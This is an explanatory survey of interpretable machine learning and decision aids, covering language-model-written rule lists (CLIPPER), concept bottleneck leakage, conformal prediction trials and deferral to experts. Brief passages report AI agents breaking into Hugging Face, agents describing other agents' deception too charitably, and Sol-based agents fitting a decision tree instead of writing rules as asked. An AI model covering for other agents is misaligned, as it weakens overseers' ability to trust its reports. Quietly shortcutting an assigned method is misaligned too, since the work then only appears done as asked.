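Wojtowicz and colleagues infer weights by assuming that preferences are linear, so a fixed amount of extra humour always makes up for a point of lost suspense. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) examines what goes wrong when that assumption is false. Kitch and Shah study ratings rather than choices between two options. For example, a hotel guest rates the location, the service and the stay as a whole, and the researcher infers how the separate ratings combine into the overall one.

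Suppose a reviewer rates a paper by the lower of its scores for soundness and contribution. A paper with scores of 2 and 2 then gets a 2, and papers with 4 and 1 or with 1 and 4 get a 1. A linear model that gives soundness the weight a and contribution the weight b ranks the balanced paper above the one with 4 and 1 only if 2a + 2b > 4a + b, which means b must be more than twice a. It ranks the balanced paper above the one with 1 and 4 only if a is more than twice b. No pair of positive weights meets both conditions. Kitch and Shah prove that for some preferences, even an additive model that gives each criterion its own rising curve will rank a substantial share of all possible pairs wrongly.

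The weights can also mislead a reader about which criterion matters more. A funder might score proposals 1 if they are both novel and feasible and 0 otherwise, so that the two criteria count equally. If the data contain 10 proposals that are only novel, 40 that are only feasible and 8 that are both, the best-fitting weighted sum without a constant term gives novelty a weight of 0.4 and feasibility a weight of 0.1. Novelty appears four times as important only because fewer proposals had novelty alone. Kitch and Shah show that this kind of imbalance can even make the less important of two criteria appear more important.

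Their alternative assumes only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall rating. The program searches all patterns that meet this condition, with a penalty for departing from a linear one, and uses held-out data to set the strength of the penalty. In simulations of an evaluator who, like the reviewer, goes by the weakest criterion, the linear model's error was about 1.2 times the new method's with 50 ratings and more than 13 times with 1,000. More data did not help the linear model much, because no weights could represent the evaluator's rule.

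On hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, the new method removed up to 69% of the error that a better model could eliminate. Its predictions of overall ratings improved much less, because most of the total error came from noise, including differences between guests.

There is reason to doubt that preferences about dilemmas and films are linear, though these results do not measure how far the weights for them are wrong. Kitch and Shah cite interviews by Keswani and colleagues about who should receive a donated kidney, in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Their own method would also fit some tastes poorly, such as enjoying some suspense but not too much. The five levels also cannot express a preference that depends on another feature. A viewer who enjoys action only in comedies can say that she likes action or that she isn't into it, and either answer will be wrong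 for some films.

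## Classification rules written by a language model

A rule that joins two conditions can describe a viewer who likes action only in comedies, which a separate weight for each condition cannot do. Learning programs usually find such rules by trying many combinations of conditions on the data. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) have a language model write the rules instead.

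The program CLIPPER gives a language model a sample of labelled cases and prompts it to write one rule as a short Python function. CLIPPER tests the rule on all the training data, keeps or rejects it, and then prompts for another. The result is a list of weighted rules that runs without the language model, so the same case always gets the same answer.

Kumar and colleagues give an example of why someone might prefer rules to a language model's own judgements. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face, its researchers worked with AI agents to write simple text patterns for sorting messages. They chose this over having the agents classify the messages directly because they had noticed that agents sometimes described other agents' deceptive behaviour too charitably.

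### Building the list one rule at a time

One run learned from 250 people to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, as 60 of them did. CLIPPER starts with a default score for everyone, here about −0.57, where a total below zero means "not a high earner". It then reweights the people so that the 60 high earners count about as much in total as the other 190, and draws a sample of 100 for the language model. In this version of CLIPPER, the model can also check up to six ideas against the full training data before it commits to a rule. Three of its checks were:

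| Conditions | High earners covered | Others covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Married, with at least a bachelor's degree | 19 | 10 |
| The same, and works at least 40 hours a week | 17 | 8 |
| The same, and is at least 30 years old | 17 | 6 |

These counts follow from the weights that Kumar and colleagues print. The model returned the last version. The threshold of 30 excluded only two people, though a reader might take it to be meaningful.

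CLIPPER then calculates the rule's weight:

weight = ½ × ln(p / q)

Here p is the total weight of the positive cases the rule covers, and q is the total weight of the negative cases it covers. If p is 0.30 and q is 0.10, the rule's weight is half the natural logarithm of 3, or about 0.55. CLIPPER also adds a tiny constant to p and q so that a rule covering no negative cases doesn't get an infinite weight. The income rule has a p of 0.141 and a q of 0.016, which gives it a weight of about 1.04. Someone who meets only this rule would score −0.57 + 1.04 = 0.47, so the list would predict a high income.

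Next, CLIPPER reduces the weight of the positive cases that the rule covers and increases the weight of the negative ones. In the simple example, it multiplies the positives by 0.58 and the negatives by 1.73, so that each group totals 0.17. Adding the same rule again would then have no effect, so the language model has to find a different pattern. In the income run, after CLIPPER had accepted two rules, the high earners among married graduates who worked at least 40 hours had a lower total weight (0.045) than the others in that group (0.057). The model next proposed a rule for married managers who worked at least 40 hours, but CLIPPER rejected it and adjusted the default score instead.

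Every accepted rule raises the score and only the default lowers it, so a reader can see why someone got a high score by looking only at the rules that person meets. The weights of later rules are harder to check. They depend on how earlier rules changed the importance of each case, so a reader cannot reproduce them by counting the people each rule covers.

### Comparison with a conventional search

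CLIPPER takes its procedure for scoring and reweighting from SLIPPER, a program of 1999 that builds each rule by searching through possible conditions. Comparing the two therefore shows what the language model contributes. Kumar and colleagues used seven data sets on subjects such as income, loan repayment, reoffending and strokes. With 1,200 training cases, the average error on held-out data was:

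| Method | Error |
| --- | --- |
| SLIPPER, searching samples of 100 cases | 23.4% |
| CLIPPER, with samples of 100 cases | 22.5% |
| SLIPPER, searching all the cases | 22.0% |
| CLIPPER, with samples and hints | 21.7% |

With equal samples, the language model wrote better rules than SLIPPER's search at all nine training-set sizes. But SLIPPER can search all the data, and when it did, it outperformed the basic version of CLIPPER once there were more than about 500 cases. In preliminary tests, the language model's average error rose slightly when its sample grew from 100 cases to 200 or 400.

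The hints list the best single condition that SLIPPER's search finds for each feature in the full data. With them, CLIPPER had a lower error than the full search at eight of the nine sample sizes. The exception was 2,000 cases, where CLIPPER's error was 21.6% and the full search's was 21.3%. In this version, a conventional search supplies the statistics and the language model combines them. It was no more accurate than some older methods. RuleFit, which produced the intensive-care rules, had an error of 21.8% with 1,200 cases.

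The gains were much larger on text. On five sets of messages and reviews, with 750 training examples, CLIPPER's average error was 14.8% and SLIPPER's was 26.0%. Little of this difference came from CLIPPER's ability to search the raw text for phrases and patterns. When CLIPPER could test only whether a word was present, as SLIPPER did, its error was still only 16.4%.

The language model may have seen these public data sets during its training. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a set of economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the model's training ended. CLIPPER with the raw text still had the lowest error, at 6.9% against 8.4% for SLIPPER. But with word tests alone, CLIPPER's error was 9.0%, so its advantage on the older sets may partly reflect the model's familiarity with them.

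### Expectations built into the rules

To test whether the language model relies on the meanings of words, Kumar and colleagues replaced the names in eight data sets with arbitrary codes. A feature such as age might become "a01" and a value such as "married" might become "v1", while the numbers stayed the same. With 250 training cases, the average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. The error rose by two to three points for predicting income, reoffending, which customers leave a phone company, and whether water is safe to drink. It fell by 2.2 points for predicting who goes to college, although a change of that size could be chance.

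The rules therefore reflect both the language model's priors and the data. Testing them on the training cases removes rules that the data clearly contradict. But 250 cases may support many different rules about equally well, and the model's priors then help determine which one it generates.

Expert approval is a weaker check on rules written by a language model. The intensive-care rules came from patient records alone, so clinicians' ratings were separate evidence. A language model is trained on the kinds of textbooks and articles that clinicians read, so clinicians who find its rules plausible may only be recognising ideas from those texts.

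A language model's prior associations could also hide problems in the data. If the model associated asthma with danger, it might never propose a rule that treated asthma as protective in pneumonia. That would keep a harmful rule out of the list, but the doctors would also lose the clue that asthmatics in the records had received unusually intensive care. One precaution would be to train CLIPPER once with the real names and once with codes. Rules that appeared in both lists would depend less on what the names mean.

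A list of rules also doesn't show how it was produced. Kumar and colleagues gave the whole task to several general-purpose coding agents, which were supposed to study the cases and write the rules themselves. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent using the model Sol downloaded existing learning software. In one of them, it fitted a decision tree and copied the tree's splits into if-then rules. When the researchers explicitly prohibited this, Sol's average error on the seven main data sets rose from 20.7% to 22.9%.

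### How many rules can a person check?

The median list length was between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the version of CLIPPER and the number of training cases, but one list had 74 rules. Kumar and colleagues consider the typical lists short enough for people to inspect, though they did not test this with readers. The intensive-care clinicians took about 20 seconds to rate each rule. At that pace, 13 rules would take a little over four minutes and 74 rules about 25 minutes. A full check would take longer, because those clinicians did not have to consider the rules' weights.

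In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured what slows people down when they use a set of rules. They gave people sets of rules about fictional aliens and had them predict an output, verify a suggested output, or decide whether a change in the input would change the output. Longer sets of rules took more time, but the greatest delays came from intermediate concepts, where one line defines a term that another line uses. Repeating a condition in several rules had little effect.

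These results favour CLIPPER's format because each rule refers directly to features in the data. A list of 13 such rules may be easier to follow than a shorter one that defines an "established worker" and uses the term elsewhere. But participants knew nothing about the aliens beyond what they read in the rules, so the experiments could test whether people could follow rules but not whether they would notice that a rule was factually wrong.

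People do not necessarily find shorter rules more convincing. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models*, collected about 3,000 judgements from online workers, who showed no strong preference for shorter rules and in some domains slightly preferred longer ones. One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a general one that includes it.

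For the income rule, "a married graduate over 30 who works full time" may sound more like a high earner than "a married graduate" does. The longer rule was more accurate on the training data, where it was right for 17 of the 23 people it covered (74%) and the shorter rule was right for 19 of 29 (66%). But the longer rule covered only six fewer people, and a reader who finds the extra details persuasive would not know that unless the list also showed the counts.

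Some faults are easy to see in a short rule. Kumar and colleagues also used CLIPPER to extract facts from doctors' notes, and one rule labels the patient female if the note contains "woman", "female" or "girl". It would mislabel a man whose note says he lives with a woman. CLIPPER combines several rules for each fact, so a reader would also have to check the others to see whether they might outweigh the mistake.

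### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

Rules about income can use features that someone has already recorded, such as age and working hours, but a photograph doesn't come with recorded features. A concept bottleneck model creates them. To identify the species of a bird, for example, one model first answers a fixed set of questions about the photograph, such as whether the bird has a grey breast. A simple second model then predicts the species from the answers alone. A user can read the answers, correct a wrong one and see how the prediction changes.

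This works only if each answer measures the concept it is named for. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem called leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about something else. Asked whether a bird has a grey breast, a person would answer 0 if it doesn't, but a model that gives scores between 0 and 1 might answer 0.2 because the bird has a blue breast or a grey head. The second model can use the 0.2 as a hint about the species.

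Suppose only one species has a blue breast, and it always gets 0.2 for "grey breast". The second model can learn to identify the species from that score. A user who reads its criteria will think it checks for grey breasts, and if she corrects the score to 0, she may make a correct prediction wrong. The risk is greatest when developers train both models together, because the first can then learn to include in its scores any information that helps the second.

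The other difficulty is choosing the concepts. Feng and colleagues begin with a small set proposed by a language model, then repeatedly remove one concept and look for a replacement. They use part of the data, such as half, to find key phrases that help predict the outcome. They give the language model a summary of these phrases, and it proposes replacement concepts as questions. The model answers these questions for every case, and the program tests the new set of concepts on the remaining data.

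In the simplest version, the program always accepts a new set that makes the remaining outcomes at least as probable as the old set did. If the new set makes them half as probable, the program accepts it half the time. The program keeps the resulting series of sets and averages their predictions. A concept that appears in most of the sets has stronger support than one that appears in a few. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough data, the method settles on the concepts that predict best, even if the language model's initial estimates are poor.

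A test of the method used real hospital notes with artificial outcomes calculated from five facts, such as whether the patient smoked or was retired. The method recovered these facts better than rival methods did. With 400 notes, it predicted the outcomes as well as a model that was given the five correct facts from the start. This is good evidence that the method can find the right facts when a few clear ones determine the outcome.

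### Predicting which heart-failure patients will return

A harder test started with a hospital's existing model, which used laboratory results and other measurements to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted. Feng and colleagues combined its risk score with four concepts from doctors' notes, trained the new model on 1,000 patients and tested it on 500 others. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.64, but the 95% interval for the new figure runs from 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement could be due to chance. The new model is also only partly readable, because it still uses the old model's risk score, and clinicians found the old model's main features difficult to interpret.

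Four clinicians rated how well they thought each concept would predict readmission, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), without knowing which method had produced it. The new method's concepts averaged 2.5, while the rival methods and the hospital's original features each averaged 2.1 or less. The clinicians liked concepts such as substance dependence, which staff often mention in notes but rarely record elsewhere. These ratings show that the concepts made sense to clinicians, but they don't show that the concepts predict readmission.

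A history of drug use appeared in 76% of the concept sets and a complex medical history in 59%. The second concept is vague enough to cause a mild form of leakage. A language model that reads a whole note might answer "yes" because the patient seems generally unwell, and a clinician would not know which details led to the answer.

Clinicians also thought that some concepts suggested ways to prevent readmissions, such as making sure patients had follow-up appointments. The model can't show that this would work. Patients with appointments may be readmitted less often because they are healthier or have more help at home, in which case booking appointments for everyone else might change little.

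### Medical rules from very few cases

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, use a language model to write and revise a complete diagnostic program. They first give the model statistics on each feature and have it write down what medical knowledge would predict, including suggested thresholds. The model writes a first program from the statistics and these predictions. It then makes small edits based on cases that the current version gets wrong, including any that the last edit broke. The system saves every version and picks the one that does best on separate validation data. As with CLIPPER, the finished program runs without the language model.

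Each branch of the program has a comment giving a reason for it, and each version comes with an explanation of the changes. A reviewer can therefore see when a threshold changed and read the language model's stated reason. The automatic checks test whether the code runs, but not whether the medical reasons are correct.

Xu and colleagues emphasise the method's results with very little data, but their main measure, F1, can be high for a program that predicts "yes" too often. Half the patients in their main tests had the condition being predicted, so a program that always predicted "yes" would have an F1 of 0.667. With ten training cases, the new method reached an F1 of 0.623 at predicting depression from blood tests. Xu and colleagues rank this first among the methods that did not give everyone the same answer, but only 53% of its predictions were correct.

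The results on a critical-care data set were more impressive. With ten training cases, the method was right 64% of the time, and none of the ten other methods exceeded 58%, but with 50 cases, three of them were more accurate. With 3,000 cases, it predicted depression with 56% accuracy, compared with 69% for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

Xu and colleagues also removed the statistics, the medical expectations or both. Accuracy on the critical-care data was:

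| Information given to the language model | 10 training cases | 3,000 training cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 57.0% | 55.4% |
| Medical expectations only | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Statistics only | 57.1% | 71.2% |
| Both | 64.1% | 70.5% |

These results are averages of only three runs, so small differences mean little. But adding the language model's medical expectations to the statistics raised accuracy by seven points with ten cases and made almost no difference with 3,000. The expectations helped most when there was too little data to test them properly. A hospital with so few cases would need clinicians to check the program's thresholds and reasons. The experiments measured the accuracy of the program's predictions but did not test whether clinicians could find its mistakes by reading the code.

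## A trial of showing people sets of possible answers

The rule lists and diagnostic programs that language models write give one answer for each case, even when another answer is nearly as likely. A doctor who sees only "melanoma" can't tell whether the model almost ruled out everything else or barely preferred melanoma to a harmless mole. One remedy is to show her a list of possible answers that gets longer when the model is less certain. Conformal prediction, a method developed by the statistician Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, builds such lists so that a chosen share of them, called the set coverage, contain the true answer. The set coverage might be 90%, for example.

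In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial to test whether these sets help people. They registered their plan before collecting the data.

### How to build a conformal set

The method works with any model that gives each possible answer a probability, even if those probabilities are poorly calibrated. It also needs some calibration cases, which have known answers and played no part in training the model. Suppose a developer has 19 photos of household objects. For each one, she calculates how far the model was from full confidence in the true answer:

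score = 1 − probability the model gave to the true answer

If the model gave "candle" a probability of 70% and the object was a candle, the score is 0.3. The developer sorts the 19 scores from smallest to largest and picks one as the threshold. With n calibration cases and an error rate of α, the threshold's position in the sorted list is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. For an error rate of 10%, that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score.

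Suppose that score is 0.85. The set for a new photo then includes every answer with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every answer to which the model gives at least 15%:

| Answer | Photo 1 | Photo 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candle | 92% | 40% |
| Bottle | 5% | 30% |
| Battery | 2% | 18% |
| Bucket | 1% | 12% |
| Conformal set | candle | candle, bottle, battery |

If the new photo comes from the same source as the 19 calibration photos, its true answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked. In 18 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the true answer at least 90% of the time, as guaranteed.

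This holds however bad the model is, though a bad model needs larger sets. The method also needs a minimum amount of data. With eight calibration cases, the formula uses the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight scores, so the set has to include every possible answer.

### Three tasks and three kinds of help

Cresswell and colleagues recruited 450 people online and gave each one of three tasks. Some saw a photo for 0.22 seconds and chose which of 20 kinds of object it showed. Others picked one of ten labels, such as gratitude or annoyance, for a Reddit comment. The rest read a sentence from Wikipedia and assigned a name in it to one of 20 types, such as politician or sports team.

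In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. Everyone practised on 20 examples, then answered 50 or 100 questions and learned the correct answer after each one. They earned a bonus for accuracy. Those who saw sets could still choose an answer outside them. The screen showed how often the sets contained the true answer, but not the model's probabilities or its ranking.

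The researchers wanted both kinds of set to miss the true answer equally often. They measured how often the top three answers missed it in the calibration data, then used that error rate to build the conformal sets. On the test questions, the two error rates were close for photos and names. For emotions, the conformal sets missed the true answer slightly more often, which should have put the people using them at a small disadvantage.

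| | Photos | Emotions | Names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's first answer is correct | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Fixed set contains the true answer | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Conformal set contains the true answer | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average size of conformal set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Effect on accuracy, fixed set against no help | 0.3* | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Effect on accuracy, conformal set against no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
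| Effect on accuracy, conformal set against fixed set | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Each effect is the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation among participants. The asterisk marks the only effect that was not statistically significant. On the emotion task, people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time and people with fixed sets 55.4%. The difference of 3.7 percentage points is about 0.4 of a standard deviation.

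Conformal sets clearly saved time on only one of the three tasks. People who had them classified names faster than both other groups did, by 0.9 of a standard deviation. On the other two tasks, no difference in speed was significant, and on the emotion task the people without help were fastest on average.

### Smaller sets or a signal of doubt?

A fixed set always has three answers, while a conformal set can shrink to one when the model is confident. The comparison was meant to isolate the benefit of varying the set's size with the model's uncertainty, but it does so only partly because the conformal sets were also smaller on average. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the gain to both differences.

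A follow-up with 50 more people suggests that set size affects accuracy substantially. The researchers rebuilt the emotion sets with the same target coverage but an average size of 2.77 instead of 2.49, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about equally well on sets of a given size in both versions, but the second version had fewer of the single-answer sets on which they did best. A trial could separate the two explanations by showing everyone three answers and marking the questions on which the model was confident. If the mark alone raised accuracy, people would be using information about the model's confidence, not just choosing from a shorter list.

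People chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as they were told it would contain the right one. On the emotion task, for example, they were told 92% and chose from the set 92% of the time, compared with 94% for fixed sets. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying sizes may help people see when to trust a set. But a fixed set contains more answers, so a person's own choice is more likely to fall inside it anyway. And people who choose outside the set on 8% of questions may do so when it contains the right answer.

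The model on its own beat the people it was helping on two of the three tasks. Its first answer was right on 67.2% of the emotion questions, eight percentage points better than people with conformal sets. On the photo task, people did better than the model with or without help. The trial, which included no experts, is good evidence that these sets improve human accuracy on everyday tasks, but a company that cared only about accuracy might have done better to let the model classify the comments itself.

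### What the guarantee omits

A set coverage of 90% is an average over all cases. Suppose that 80 of every 100 patients have light skin and their sets contain the true diagnosis 95% of the time, while the other 20 have dark skin and their sets contain it 70% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, as promised. A doctor who reads "90%" beside a dark-skinned patient's set will trust it too much.

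In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) find that applied researchers sometimes mistakenly describe conformal sets as a personalised measure of uncertainty. No method can guarantee coverage for each individual without further assumptions about the data.

The 90% is also an average over the calibration samples that the developer might have drawn. By chance, a sample of 19 photos may include too many easy ones, which makes the threshold too strict. About one in twelve samples of this size produces a threshold with true coverage below 80%. This variation is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

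The rank argument also fails if new cases differ from the calibration cases. A hospital might buy a different camera or start to see younger patients, and nothing on the screen would show that the 90% no longer applied. Sets do not reliably get larger when the model lacks relevant data. In Phillips and colleagues' example, a bird classifier receives a picture of an apple. The model could give "robin" 95%, and the conformal set would then contain only "robin".

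### Who gains from the sets

In the photo task, the model was particularly bad at recognising some objects, such as bandages and buckets. On several of these, people who saw its sets did worse than people without help. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, ran further preregistered trials to test whether sets help equally across different groups of cases, such as photos of men and women. They calculated how much the sets raised people's accuracy on each group, then took the difference between the largest and smallest gain.

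The gains were unequal between groups. The usual remedy, calibrating each group separately so that all have the same set coverage, widened the gap. Ordinary calibration tends to give more coverage than the target to a group that is easy for the model to predict, and less to a difficult one. Equalising coverage requires adding answers to the difficult group's sets and can remove some from the easy group's. People choose better from small sets, so the group that already had the better predictions benefits most.

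Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the average set size equal across groups instead, which was associated with smaller gaps in their trials. However, the difficult group's sets will then omit the true answer more often. A doctor may be able to make up for this if she knows which patients the model handles badly and can choose an answer outside the set. If she has to choose from the set, she will be wrong whenever it omits the true answer.

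### Sets that contain every answer

A set can also contain the right answer as often as promised because it includes every possible answer. Adetunji and Oyewusi (2026), in *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction*, used recordings of the womb's electrical activity to predict which pregnancies would end before 37 weeks. The data came from 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended early. Earlier studies had reported AUCs above 0.80 on such recordings, but some had cut each recording into segments and used segments from the same woman for both training and testing. When Adetunji and Oyewusi kept each woman's data together, the AUC was 0.493, no better than guessing.

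The conformal sets still had 89.7% coverage, against a target of 90%. But 72.7% of the sets contained both outcomes, so they could not be wrong. The other 27.3% gave a single answer, which was right 62.4% of the time. The overall coverage is therefore 72.7% + (27.3% × 62.4%) = 89.7%.

In their results table, Adetunji and Oyewusi compare the 62.4% with the 12.7% of women who gave birth early and describe it as 4.9 times higher. A more useful comparison is with predicting a full-term birth for every woman in the study, which would have been right 87.3% of the time. Adetunji and Oyewusi rightly recommend that researchers report set coverage together with the share of undecided sets and the accuracy of single answers.

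### Referring the undecided cases

If a woman's set contains both outcomes, the preterm-birth system makes no decision and refers her to a clinician. The number of these undecided sets determines how much work such a system leaves for people.

In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) tried this with 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The system predicted from the facts of each case whether the Court had found a violation. It would decide clear cases itself and send the rest to a lawyer. After tuning, it was right on 96.8% of the cases it decided, up from 85.9%. Wrong decisions that no lawyer would have reviewed fell from 3.8% of all cases to 0.5%.

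By these figures, the tuned system decided only about one case in six and left the rest for lawyers, while the untuned one decided roughly a quarter. The Court found a violation in 89.8% of the cases, so a program that always predicted a violation would have seemed accurate. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, also counts an error as caught once it reaches a lawyer, but the study did not test whether lawyers would correct it.

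The answers in a set can also help decide who should take the case. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) accept the model's answer if it is the only one in the set. Otherwise, they compare the experts' past records on just the answers in the set. Suppose a set contains melanoma and a harmless mole. The case goes to a dermatologist who is right 90% of the time when choosing between those two but 75% overall, rather than to a colleague who is right 70% of the time on those two but 85% overall.

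A system that learns from data when to refer a case, and to whom, needs many examples labelled by every expert. In tests with few such labels, the method of Bary and colleagues reached similar accuracy with up to 91.3% fewer of them. However, they simulated the experts on skin lesions, and real dermatologists may not make errors in such stable patterns.

### How should a person choose from a set?

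People who make the final decision still have to use the set to make one choice. Hullman and colleagues argue that there is no single best way to do this, even for someone who has no information about the case that the model lacks. The set does not show which of its answers are more likely, so the choice depends on the person's other assumptions.

Suppose that half of a doctor's patients with a certain kind of rash have eczema, a third have psoriasis and a sixth have melanoma. The model returns a set with psoriasis and melanoma, and the stated coverage is 90%. She could use it in several ways:

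- She keeps her usual odds of two to one between psoriasis and melanoma and shares the 90% between them. That gives psoriasis 60%, melanoma 30% and eczema 10%, so she treats the patient for psoriasis.
- She ignores eczema and considers the other two equally likely, which gives her no reason to prefer either diagnosis.
- She prepares for the worst condition in the set and sends the patient to a specialist at once.

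The 60% has no firm basis, because the 90% coverage does not apply to this particular set. If the doctor had records of how often each diagnosis was right when the model returned exactly this set, she could use those frequencies instead. Few doctors will have such records, and the number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of diagnoses.

People seem to use sets in different ways. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which some participants labelled an image themselves and then checked whether their answer was in the set, while others read the set first and considered only those labels. Clinicians interviewed by Lu and colleagues said they might use a set to rule out a dangerous condition before giving a drug.

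A doctor may also have learned from the patient that the spot has doubled in size, which the model could not see in the photo. This would give her a reason to favour melanoma, or even a diagnosis outside the set, but she can't work out from the set how much that information should count.

### Restricting people to the set

An experiment that predates this critique suggests that limiting people's choices is a practical solution. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) had 2,751 people make 194,407 judgements about what images showed. In one version, people had to choose an answer from the conformal set, while in the other, the instructions encouraged them to do so but let them choose something else. People were more accurate when they had to choose from the set.

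*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) gives the rationale for a strict rule that people must choose from the set. People who may choose an answer outside the set do well only if they know when to do so. The strict rule also lets the developer adjust the error rate to suit the people who use the system. A higher error rate makes the sets smaller and the choice easier, but more of the sets lack the true answer, which guarantees a mistake.

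Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a person who picks the right answer from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it. One response then provides evidence about several settings, so the program can drop poor settings and find the best one in fewer trials.

A strict rule will sometimes harm people who would have been right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, propose a way to keep the rate of such cases below a chosen limit, and find that less harm comes with lower average accuracy.

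The experiment does not settle the problem Hullman and colleagues raise about people who know things the model doesn't. Participants saw the same images as the model and had no patient to question, so they had little reason to choose an answer outside the set except their own reading of the image. A doctor who has learned something relevant from the patient loses more by having to choose from the set. The experiment supports strict sets for routine classification, where the person and the model see the same thing, but is much weaker evidence for using them in a consultation.

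### Probabilities and frequency displays

A calibrated probability is easier to act on than a set of possible answers. Suppose a doctor thinks missing a melanoma is nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral. She should then refer any patient whose chance of melanoma is above 10%. In the example with 19 calibration cases, the threshold excluded every answer below 15%, so the set would leave out melanoma at 12%, although this doctor would want to refer the patient. It would include melanoma at 16% and at 80% without showing the difference.

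Probabilities have drawbacks too. When there are many possible answers, calibrating all the probabilities takes far more data than calibrating a set. Also, a model's 12% may be correct for patients with similar photos but wrong for those among them whose spots have doubled in size. Hullman and colleagues point out that the usual argument for trusting a calibrated probability assumes the person has no such extra information.

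People can also find a percentage hard to use. A frequency display shows the percentage as a number of equally likely outcomes. For example, a bus app might show 20 dots along a timeline, each representing a 1 in 20 chance that the bus comes at that time. If two dots lie before 8:05, a passenger who reaches the stop at 8:05 has a 10% chance of having missed the bus.

Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, had people decide when to leave for a bus and rewarded good decisions. With a display of 50 dots, people's choices were worth 97% of the best possible expected payoff, about five percentage points more than the choices of people who saw only a single predicted time. Written statements of the uncertainty worked less well, and their effect depended on which probability they gave.

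The dots show how likely each outcome is, which a conformal set does not. They suit arrival times particularly well, because times have an order and a passenger can count the dots before or after a given time. Diagnoses have no such order, though a display could still colour 12 dots in 100 to show a 12% chance of melanoma. Cresswell and colleagues withheld the model's probabilities from everyone in their main trial, so the trial can't show whether people would have done better with probabilities than with sets.

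### Sets tied to clinical actions

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) suggests that conformal methods have had limited practical impact because a prediction is almost never the final goal. A doctor has to choose an action, and the harm from a mistake depends on which action she takes. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives a rule for choosing an action given a set of possible diagnoses. For each action, the rule takes the worst harm that could result if the true diagnosis is in the set, and adds a small allowance for the chance that it isn't.

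Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, apply this rule to medical images. Their costs for melanoma appear below, next to invented costs for a harmless mole:

| Action | Cost if mole | Cost if melanoma | Worst cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine follow-up | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Referral to a dermatologist | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Biopsy | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Urgent specialist care | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If the set contains both diagnoses, the rule recommends a biopsy, because a biopsy has the lowest worst-case loss. If the set contains only the mole, the rule recommends routine follow-up. Even with a 5% allowance for a missed melanoma, the loss for follow-up is 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is still lower than for the other actions.

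A set can contain the true diagnosis and still lead to a harmful action, so Li and Yu add a penalty for actions that would be dangerous if a severe disease were present. On chest X-rays of patients with suspected COVID-19 or other lung disease, this cut the share of severe cases that would have received no action from 4.68% to 0.54%. The average loss score across all patients tripled, from 0.39 to 1.18, because more healthy people received unnecessary care. When they halved the loss score for dangerous actions, the share of severe cases receiving no action rose to 3.05%. The result therefore depends on a value judgement that clinicians have to make, and five clinicians helped to set the scores.

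The sets would be of little use to a reader. For skin lesions, they contained an average of 6.2 of the eight possible diagnoses, and a doctor would mostly see the recommended action. Li and Yu tested their method only on old images with known diagnoses, so they could not observe what doctors would do with the recommendations or what would happen to patients.

Their system does report when it has too little evidence about a group. Among 42 patients with squamous-cell carcinoma, a less common skin cancer, it made no dangerous recommendations. Li and Yu still refused to certify that the error rate for this cancer was below 5%. If the true rate were 6.9%, 42 cases without an error would still happen about one time in twenty. The researchers had also tested many versions of the system, which makes a lucky run more likely. After correcting for this, they could rule out only error rates above 21.6%.

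## Child-welfare risk scores and the families missing from the data

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The tool gives hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 but doesn't show how many cases are behind it. Li and Yu, by comparison, could count the 42 patients behind their result for squamous-cell carcinoma and decide that 42 were too few.

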